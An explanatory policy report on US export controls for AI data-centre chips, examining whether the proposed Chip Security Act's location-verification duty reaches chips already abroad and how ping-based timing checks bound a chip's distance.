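# Whether chip location verification can reach AI chips already abroad, and what chip tracking cannot show

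## What chip location verification is and which chips are already abroad

Chip location verification is any method of checking whether an AI chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. An AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains or runs AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States restricts the export of these chips to China and several other countries. Smugglers evade the restrictions, usually by buying chips in a country where the sale is legal and then moving them to a restricted one. An inspector can check a chip's location by visiting the building and reading serial numbers. Most current interest is in a remote method, in which a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. The delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the computer.

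CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Congress may soon require these checks. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December 2026, includes the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. By then, companies had been shipping AI chips abroad for years, both legally and illegally, without such a requirement.

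### What a licence records

AI chips are closely related to the graphics processors in gaming computers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the data-centre versions do many calculations in parallel and have high memory bandwidth, meaning they read and write data quickly. Training a large language model requires both. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a history of the controls, says the restrictions on these chips have two main aims, to slow China's progress in advanced chips and the AI that depends on them, and to keep the American lead. Both aims reflect a military concern, because Chinese policy seeks to turn commercial advances to military use and the same chip can serve either purpose.

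The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls, mainly through export licences. The exporter tells BIS who is buying, how many chips, where they are going and how they will be used, and BIS approves or refuses the transaction. After delivery, an owner who sends the chip to another country (a reexport) or passes it to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer) may need another licence. Foreign resellers are liable too.

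Tracking a chip is much harder than keeping a legal claim on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are sold. Nvidia sells some directly to the final customer, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world. Once a reseller has sold the chips, Nvidia and the server builder are legally responsible for what happens next only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Sellers must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid knowledge. Even so, a seller can often be unaware of a planned diversion and therefore not be responsible for it.

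The government's own records do not show where the chips are now. BIS holds the quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that those figures add up shipments over time and do not show what is in a given building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, except for a group of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must also report twice a year. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

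Finding that a chip is in Thailand means little without a record of where it should be. CSET therefore wants a single body to record the intended location of every chip, even after the chip has changed owners several times.

### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The rules set limits on a chip's performance, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fall just under them. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of the A100 and H100. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, BIS ended that workaround with a rule based on total processing performance (roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles) and performance density. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has fewer cores but fast memory and is better suited to running models than training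 them.

| Nvidia chip | When sale to China was lawful |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Until October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | From their release after October 2022 until the tighter rule of October 2023 took effect that autumn |
| H20 | Without a licence from its release until April 2025; under licence after a reversal in July 2025 |
| H200 | Under licence, after a change of policy on 15 January 2026 |
| B300 (Blackwell generation) | At no point; BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence |

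Some Chinese buyers faced tighter limits than these, because BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for many more goods.

Sources disagree about when the H20 export control began, but April 2025 is the better date. The Congressional Research Service's table gives May, but its footnote cites an Nvidia securities filing of 9 April, and the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also dates the block to April. The administration reversed its decision in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

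The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate cited in Tang and Tran (2026), *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class exported from the United States to China or Macau. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places. BIS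 kept the presumption of denial for reexports and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit the promises about users once the chips are in China, where a buyer can redirect the chips after import and a shell company can hide who benefits.

Deliveries were slow to follow permission. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in late February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. In mid-July another official spoke of "very few" shipments, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that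 Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

The rules for third countries changed separately. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it in May. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

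### Five groups of chips

A location requirement is easiest to apply to chips that have not yet left the United States or the factory. The government can make location verification a condition of export, and the manufacturer can prepare the chips for it before shipment.

Chips that went lawfully to a permitted country before any tracking rule existed are a much harder case. Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy H100s without a licence, and such a company never agreed to any check. The new rule covers chips going to Malaysia or changing hands within it, but it does not obviously cover a server that stays in the same rack with the same owner and customers. To verify that server's location, somebody would have to persuade or compel the owner to install new software.

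Chinese companies also hold chips they bought lawfully: A100s from before October 2022, and later A800s, H800s, H20s and H200s. Confirming that one of these chips is in China would often reveal no violation, because the sale allowed it to be there. For an H200, BIS would want to check the terms about its users.

Not all of these chips are on the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each buyer's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS those chips were already in China.

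Most smuggled chips start out, on paper, as lawful exports to a permitted country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000. Chips are smuggled to other countries too. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. CSET calls diversion to China indisputable, though it concedes that nobody knows the volume. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that there was no evidence of any diversion, a position that is now hard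 to defend.

The line between lawful purchase and smuggling is in dispute. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole through which Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad may have obtained Blackwell chips, the generation above the H200. At the July hearing reported by AsiaOne, Representative Bill Huizenga objected that the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had got through smuggling or loopholes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that a company without a licence should disclose its own violation. Some of these chips may never have left the country the exporter sent them to, in which case a location check would match the export paperwork.

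The last group is chips from designers outside the United States, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. US law can apply even to these, because it covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that using them would also be a violation. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. But there is no American exporter on which to impose a condition, and Huawei has no evident reason to build in a location check that reports to an American company.

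### Four questions about one server

Four questions about a chip matter to a regulator: where it is, who controls it, who uses it, and what it computed. Even a perfect location check would settle only the first. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification into three kinds, covering a chip's final location, its user and its use. Their user category includes both the companies that acquire chips and the companies that get access to them. These are treated separately here because one firm can own a server and rent it to another on a different continent.

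A hypothetical server with eight H100s sits in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A distributor sold it lawfully in 2024 to a Malaysian company, which registered it at that address. A nearby computer sends the chips a message, and their signed replies come back fast enough to be consistent with Johor. Early versions of this method can be uncertain by a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran, so the result might not distinguish Johor from Singapore. If the result is genuine, though, it rules out mainland China.

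The company on the invoice may not control the server. It could have sold the server to a firm whose parent is in Shenzhen, or been a front for that firm from the start. Ownership matters legally because BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications from such buyers, wherever they are. But the chips' reply times don't reveal who owns the server, and they stay the same after a sale if the server hasn't moved. An investigator would need corporate filings, contracts and payment records to find the real owner.

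Even if the Malaysian company is genuine and still owns the server, it may rent the chips out over the internet. CSIS reports critics' objection that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and Tech Policy Press carried the same objection. The US government has accepted that remote access is a problem, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to escape existing restrictions. The owner will usually know which account pays the bill but may not know who is behind it. Tang and Tran describe Chinese-linked customers who rented through intermediaries to hide their identity.

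The chips might be training a large model, answering a chatbot's users or simulating the weather. The Center for AI Safety, which defends location verification against the charge that it is spyware, stresses that the timing method reveals nothing about the models, data or computations on a chip. That is reassuring for a customer worried about trade secrets, but a regulator who wants to know about a training run needs other evidence. Even studying this server more closely might not be enough. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened discussed how a customer could split a sensitive job across roughly ten clusters, so that the share running in Johor would look like ordinary commercial work.

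## The Chip Security Act and the chips it would cover

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a check that can show whether someone has diverted exported AI chips to a country such as China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, saying that the necessary technology existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill the same month.

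Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy and authorises spending for most US defence activities. Congress almost always passes that bill, so a measure has better prospects inside it than alone. House committee leaders released a first draft on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and in late June Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment. By mid-July the Senate's managers expected to add it to their version too, along with two related bills, according to an article republished by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking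 equipment. Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

None of this guaranteed a place in the final text. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led lobbying to strip a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change in December 2026 to the reaction in both parties to testimony by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Lawmakers questioned him about chip diversion and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang denied sharing sensitive information. Tim Scott, who chairs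 the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three chip bills shortly before he led the hearing, which allowed negotiators to include them.

The negotiated bill of 8 December 2026 runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it as soon as that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The new controls were not yet law on 9 December, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days.

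Huizenga's 28 June amendment sets out the Act's full wording (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed details between June and December. They did soften the MATCH Act, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite. The June wording is still a good guide to how the Act would treat older chips, but the final text could be broader or narrower.

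### The duty and its deadlines

The House's June version mainly directs the Secretary of Commerce to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

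Two qualifications could shrink this duty. The Secretary may rely only on techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the Act becomes law, so a method that matures a year later could not be used until a second round of rules. Under the June wording, the requirement also applies only so far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself sends to Congress, so the department would lighten its own duty if it recommended light checks. The March committee version had a stronger phrase here, "to the maximum extent practicable", which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

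The duty covers only diversion. If a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia over the internet, the server has not gone to a destination of concern, so a mechanism that confirms its location has worked as intended. The department's opening study is broader because it must look for ways to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". McGuire said that the December legislation would separately make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access.

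The table shows the June deadlines, with dates worked out on the assumption that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Latest time allowed | Date if signed on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and the requirement itself | One year | 31 December 2027 |
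| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years, then yearly for three more years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary wants one | Two years after an assessment | 31 December 2030, following the first assessment |

The department would have a tight schedule in the first year, with about two months between recommending mechanisms and proposing regulations, and about three more to take public comments and finish the rule. The proposed regulations would also have to specify who in the supply chain must comply, which the June version leaves open. It attaches the duty to a product, which passes through designers, server builders, distributors and owners.

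The department would also decide whether anyone has to report a failed check. The final rule "may include" a requirement to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering or spoofing. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Without that requirement, the Act would not specifically oblige a company to report a failed check.

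In the later assessments, the department would have to study ways to prevent tampering, their effect on chip performance, the risk that they introduce new security vulnerabilities, and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them at scale. The list does not name workload verification (checks on what a chip computed), but a catch-all item on unauthorised use could cover it.

### Audits, company statements and pings

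A chip security mechanism can be something outside the chip. The June version lists several kinds and lets the Secretary choose different ones for different regions and companies.

Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site would qualify. So would periodic attestations, in which a company formally states that none of its chips are missing. (Engineers also use "attestation" to mean a chip's own signed proof of identity.) The company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of a company that is, or be an entity the Secretary considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries must also certify that they have continuous and secure control of the chips, from operation through repair to disposal. A large American cloud company running its own building in Malaysia could plausibly meet that condition, but a distributor could not if it never sees the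 servers again after selling them.

The third option is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to messages from a trusted computer called a landmark server. Secure software or firmware on the chip must send the replies. The Secretary may also accept any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

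A final rule could comply with the Act's June wording without requiring any pings. Or the department might require pings only where it sees a high risk of smuggling, and otherwise rely on statements from American cloud companies and audits for a few large foreign buyers. Press accounts usually describe the Act as a tracking requirement, which is a fair summary of its purpose but not of what the wording requires.

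The choice also affects older chips. An auditor can read the serial number on a processor sold in 2021 as easily as on one sold in 2028, whereas pings would depend on whether the older model can accept suitable firmware. So, at least for audits, the main obstacle to covering chips already abroad is the legal requirement that the Act apply to them.

### Why an older chip that stays put appears to be exempt

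The June version takes its three key terms (export, reexport and in-country transfer) from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute under which BIS runs export controls. For a physical product, export and reexport mean a shipment across a border. In-country transfer covers a change of end use or end user.

The duty to have a mechanism arises only when one of these three events happens, and none of them happens to a server that stays in one rack with the same user and the same use.

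"Any product that is exported" could also describe a class of goods, as in a rule that any car that is imported must have seat belts. A chip sold abroad in 2024 would belong to that class, so every covered chip abroad would need a mechanism once the rule took effect. In support of this reading, BIS could point out that a later clause, on stronger mechanisms, refers to "the time the product is exported", while the main duty does not.

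The narrower reading is more convincing. When the drafters meant to include past shipments, as in the list of enforcement powers, they wrote "has been exported". Listing in-country transfers would also add very little if the duty already covered every chip that had ever gone abroad. American courts are reluctant to attach new duties to completed transactions unless Congress has clearly told them to, and Congress could easily have added a sentence requiring owners of older chips to install a mechanism.

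The exemption does not cover all old chips. A company that moves its server from Malaysia to Thailand reexports it. A company that keeps its server in place but puts it to a materially different end use may have made an in-country transfer. Moving the server between Malaysian cities for the same user and use would not meet any of the three definitions. A record that still listed the old address would be wrong, even though no one had broken the rule on mechanisms.

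### Powers to verify, record and demand information

The June version gives the Secretary three further powers, and these do reach beyond new shipments, though it is hard to say how far.

One is a power to verify, in whatever manner the Secretary thinks appropriate, the ownership and location of a covered product that "has been exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". The past tense covers a chip exported in 2024. But the Secretary may use the power only "in carrying out this subsection", and the subsection is mostly about the duty to fit mechanisms. An owner's lawyer would argue that the power therefore doesn't cover chips that are exempt from the duty. BIS would answer that verifying older chips helps it find smuggling intermediaries, which is one of the aims the same subsection lists for the later assessments. BIS seems to have the stronger argument, because the drafters used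 a different tense for the power than for the duty.

The power to keep a record has the broadest wording. The record may include the location and current end user of each covered product, with no mention of when it was shipped. This would be a chip registry, unlike anything BIS has now, and it could in principle include all the AI chips already delivered.

To fill the registry, the Secretary could demand information about a product "being exported", reexported or transferred. The demand could go to anyone who helps to design, make, sell, distribute or export the product or to transfer it under licence, and to anyone responsible for its oversight or physical security. Because this wording is also in the present tense, a distributor that sold one batch of servers in 2024 and then left the business could say that it is not involved with any product now being exported. Nvidia exports constantly,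 so that argument would not be open to it. And because the Secretary could demand whatever information the record needs, BIS could reasonably ask Nvidia about chips it sold years ago as well as those it ships today.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, concluded in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March committee version's demands for information would bind companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips, even when they need no export licence. It expected the companies to have the information readily available and the total cost to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a burden as significant. Expecting the information to be readily available seems reasonable for Nvidia's direct sales but optimistic for a server that has passed through two resellers, since the manufacturer may never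 have learned the final buyer's name.

The Act is weakest against foreign owners. The list of people who must answer does not mention owners or users as such. A company that guards its own data centre might count as involved in "physical security", but only if the chips inside are being exported or transferred. Even where the wording covers a foreign owner, BIS cannot simply send an officer into a building in another country, so it has to rely on commercial pressure. A violation of the Act would count as a violation of the 2018 export control statute and carry its penalties, and BIS can refuse future licences or put a company on the Entity List. A Malaysian cloud company that plans to buy next year's Nvidia chips would have good reason to cooperate, much more than an owner with no further business in American technology.

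Some cooperative owners may find that the requirements conflict with their own country's law. The proposed regulations would have to explain how the requirements apply in countries with data privacy laws or data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay in the country. The June version calls for flexibility in those countries but does not specify what form it would take.

### Exclusions and the waiver

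The Act covers chips and computers in several export control categories, along with functionally equivalent products, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It therefore excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The Secretary must keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

The Act exempts chips in the United States from every requirement, so American data centres don't have to prove where their hardware is. But a front company could buy servers for an address in California and then ship them abroad illegally. A smuggler who ignores the licence requirement will also ignore the requirement that exported chips have a location check. The smuggled chips would therefore have a working check only if Nvidia had also put one in its domestic products.

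The Act places obligations on the company that designs the chips, but a company that only manufactures them, as TSMC does for Nvidia, has no obligations as their manufacturer.

The chip industry will probably care most about the exclusions concerning what a mechanism may do. Nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. The June version gives two examples: a kill switch, which lets someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it from working outside an approved area. The Act also does not direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that meaningfully weakens the chip's cybersecurity.

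These provisions establish only that Congress has not ordered kill switches. They do not ban them, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority. But a Secretary who required kill switches would have to find the power elsewhere in export law. A check under this Act could show that a chip had gone missing, but the Act would not require anyone to build in a way to switch it off.

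If the hardware exclusion means that any location check the department mandates has to work without redesigning the processor, engineers will have to build it with the security features that current models already have. Some of the software they write might then also run on chips sold before the rule.

The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the Act's requirements. The concern is evidently that buyers might turn to Huawei or another foreign designer to avoid being checked. The Secretary would have to assess the competitiveness of such chips every year. Congress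 would get at least 30 days' notice of a waiver, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Four servers in 2028

Suppose that the final rule takes effect on 31 December 2027, with the June wording intact.

In a simple case, an American server builder ships a new machine with eight Nvidia chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, in March 2028. The shipment is an export, or a reexport if the machine comes from a factory in Taiwan, so the chips must have a mechanism for verifying their location. If the department has chosen pings for Malaysian buyers, the chips will respond to a landmark server from the day the owner turns them on. If it has chosen audits, an inspector will visit periodically. If the machine disappears, BIS might learn of it from the exporter, provided the final rule includes the optional duty to report failed checks.

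A server in the next row holds eight H100s that a distributor lawfully sold to a Malaysian company in 2024. It has never moved, and the company still uses it for the same work. The main duty does not require the company to install software or admit an auditor. BIS could enter the server in its registry and ask Nvidia what it knows about the sale. It could also try to verify the location, most simply by asking the company to show the server to an inspector. If the company declined, BIS could treat the refusal as a warning sign the next time somebody applied for a licence to ship chips there, but it would struggle to argue that the company had broken the rule on mechanisms.

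The exemption could end unintentionally. Sending the server to Singapore for repair would be a reexport, and so would sending it home. It is less clear whether renting the server to a new customer who logs in from abroad would count as a transfer. The customer would be using the chips in the everyday sense, but the server would not have moved and its owner would still operate it. The December legislation reportedly deals with remote access through a separate licence requirement, which suggests that Congress does not expect the definition of a transfer to cover rentals.

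Suppose the Malaysian company sells its 2024 server to a nearby firm, which leaves it in the same rack. The end user has changed, so this is an in-country transfer, and the chips need a mechanism even though they were designed without one. An audit would be the obvious choice, but it is less clear who must arrange it, because the American exporter has not been involved for four years and the seller and buyer are both Malaysian. Since 19 November 2026 many transfers within Malaysia have needed a BIS licence, and BIS could make the mechanism a condition of that licence. But if the seller doesn't apply, the server looks to officials in Washington just like one that has never changed hands. A buyer could also acquire the company instead of the server. The named user would then stay the same, and it would be harder to argue that a transfer took place.

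The remaining server also went to Malaysia in 2024, but smugglers took it on to Shenzhen within weeks. That reexport was already illegal without the Act. If the Shenzhen owner resold the machine in 2028, the sale would be an in-country transfer within China, and in theory the chips would then need a mechanism, but nobody involved would comply. The registry would be more useful here than that requirement. With serial numbers from Nvidia and invoices from the distributor, BIS could establish that eight chips went to a company that no longer exists, and could look for other purchases by the same people. That might help prosecute the intermediaries, but it would not show that the chips were in Shenzhen.

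### The cost to the government and the pace of the rules

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that the committee's version would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which Congress would have to appropriate separately. The staff would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the required reports.

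The estimate does not mention staff to inspect data centres abroad or to build a registry of every chip. The bill allows the Secretary to do these things but does not require them, so an estimate of what it requires can leave them out. But ten people would make little progress on a worldwide inventory, particularly one that included chips sold before the rule. If BIS wants to make serious use of its powers over older chips, it will need a larger budget or will have to have companies do most of the work.

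The $12 million figure does not include what Nvidia would spend on software or what buyers would spend on audits. The office did not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business, reasoning that exporters have no presumption of approval. It expected BIS to deny more licences, but expected very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

Critics disagree about whether the timetable is too slow or too ambitious. Rehman, who published a critique on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 and disclaims any legal experience, considers the deadlines far too long. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure extended them. Rehman expects AI to reach a critical level of capability in less time than some of the deadlines allow. Since the deadlines are only upper limits, Rehman wants the public to press the Commerce Department to finish early.

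This complaint applies more strongly to the later stage than to the first. A year is not long for a federal agency to study a technical problem, propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version. But stronger, more tamper-resistant mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030, even if the department started from its first assessment. The delay also leaves more chips abroad outside the main duty, which does not cover chips shipped before the final rule. At the current pace of sales, a year's shipments would add a great many.

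Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the provision on audits. Inspections on a known schedule give a dishonest owner time to prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. A chip auditor's task is slightly different, because the auditor is usually checking for something that should be present, whereas a nuclear inspector may be looking for something that should not. But advance notice would still give the owner of a half-empty data centre time to borrow or fake the missing servers. The Secretary could fix this in the regulations, because "periodic" does not rule out unannounced visits.

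The industry association, by contrast, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. If that is true, even a one-year deadline would be too short. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. According to his account, as relayed by Newsroom America, they said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing.

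## Ping-based location checks on Nvidia chips

Ping-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a computer in Singapore within a few milliseconds, the chip must be within a certain distance of Singapore, whatever address its owner has given. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept this method but would not require it.

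### How one check works

Other ways of locating a chip are more precise than timing but easier to falsify. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared them. GPS is accurate to within about 3 to 100 metres, but satellite signals often fail to penetrate a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi networks also have a poor security record. Timing is harder to manipulate but accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km. That is often precise enough for a regulator who only needs to know that a chip is not in China.

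An unsigned explainer with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on that study and on interviews with seven academics to describe a full system. In outline, a check works like this:

1. The chip's server opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer stored in its security hardware.
2. The landmark sends a fresh random number and starts timing.
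3. The chip signs the number with its secret key. The ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine passes the signed reply on, because most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves.
4. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the system combines their results.

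The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature ties the reply to one chip, provided the secret key has never left that chip. The landmark keeps the shortest of 20 reply times, which is the best guide to distance because congestion can only slow a reply down.

The owner has to cooperate to some extent. Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so somebody must configure the firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.

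### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip the signal covers the distance twice, so for a round-trip time of *t* milliseconds the greatest possible distance *d* in kilometres is

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t

Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows at most about 100 km of fibre between the landmark and the chip.

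If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 ms, the chip is no more than 800 km away. A circle of that radius covers peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and the southern tip of Thailand. The main island of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the round trip through fibre alone would take almost 20 ms. The chip is therefore outside China, but it could be in any of several countries.

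Some signals, such as radio, travel faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator might base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum. That would raise it to 150 km per millisecond, or 1,200 km for the Singapore reply, which still excludes Hainan. No signal could beat this limit, but honest owners would need a reply in 5.3 ms instead of 8 to prove that a chip is within 800 km. After trying some real ping times, IAPS suspected that the stricter rule might fail to confirm nearby chips in more than half of cases.

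A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little. A server in Johor might be 40 km by fibre from a Singapore landmark, a round trip of 0.4 ms. If its reply took 8 ms, routers and computers would account for nearly all of the delay. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to the IAPS website in New York, which might travel through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and cover 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The delay alone would show only that the sender was within about 11,000 km of New York, a range that includes Beijing.

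More landmarks narrow down where the chip could be. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply from the Johor server in 4 ms, the chip must also be within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur. That rules out the Thai city of Hat Yai, which the Singapore reading alone did not, but the chip could still be in either Johor or Singapore.

A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or behind a badly configured firewall. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply either. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November would not have replied even if Nvidia had equipped them for pings. Smugglers usually divert chips before anyone installs them, so the first sign of trouble would often be that a server never came online at its declared address.

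### Why variation in honest replies matters

The 100-kilometre rule treats the whole delay as travel time. The resulting limit on the chip's distance is safe but looser than necessary, because part of every delay is processing time. A verifier can get a tighter limit by learning how long honest replies from a site usually take and allowing for that.

To do this, the verifier measures many honest replies. Call the fastest *Tmin*. The verifier also needs a pass mark, *T*, set high enough that nearly all honest replies arrive in time. A chip that is *d* kilometres further away than it should be takes an extra 2*d*/*c* to reply, where *c* is the speed of light in fibre. If that chip otherwise replies as quickly as the fastest honest one, it will still pass whenever Tmin + 2d/c is no greater than T. Rearranging gives the greatest extra distance that could go unnoticed:

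d = c(T − Tmin) / 2

If honest replies from one building take between 3 and 8 ms and the verifier accepts replies of up to 8 ms, the 5 ms gap means a chip could be moved up to 500 km away and still pass. This gap exists because delays vary from one reply to the next as messages pass through an operating system, a network card and the public internet. If the delay were a constant 3 ms, the verifier could subtract it.

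Unlike the simple speed limit, the tighter result assumes that nobody can make the fixed part of the delay shorter than it was when the verifier measured it. A government could therefore more easily defend in court a claim that a chip was within 800 km of Singapore than a claim that it was within 100 km of a particular building.

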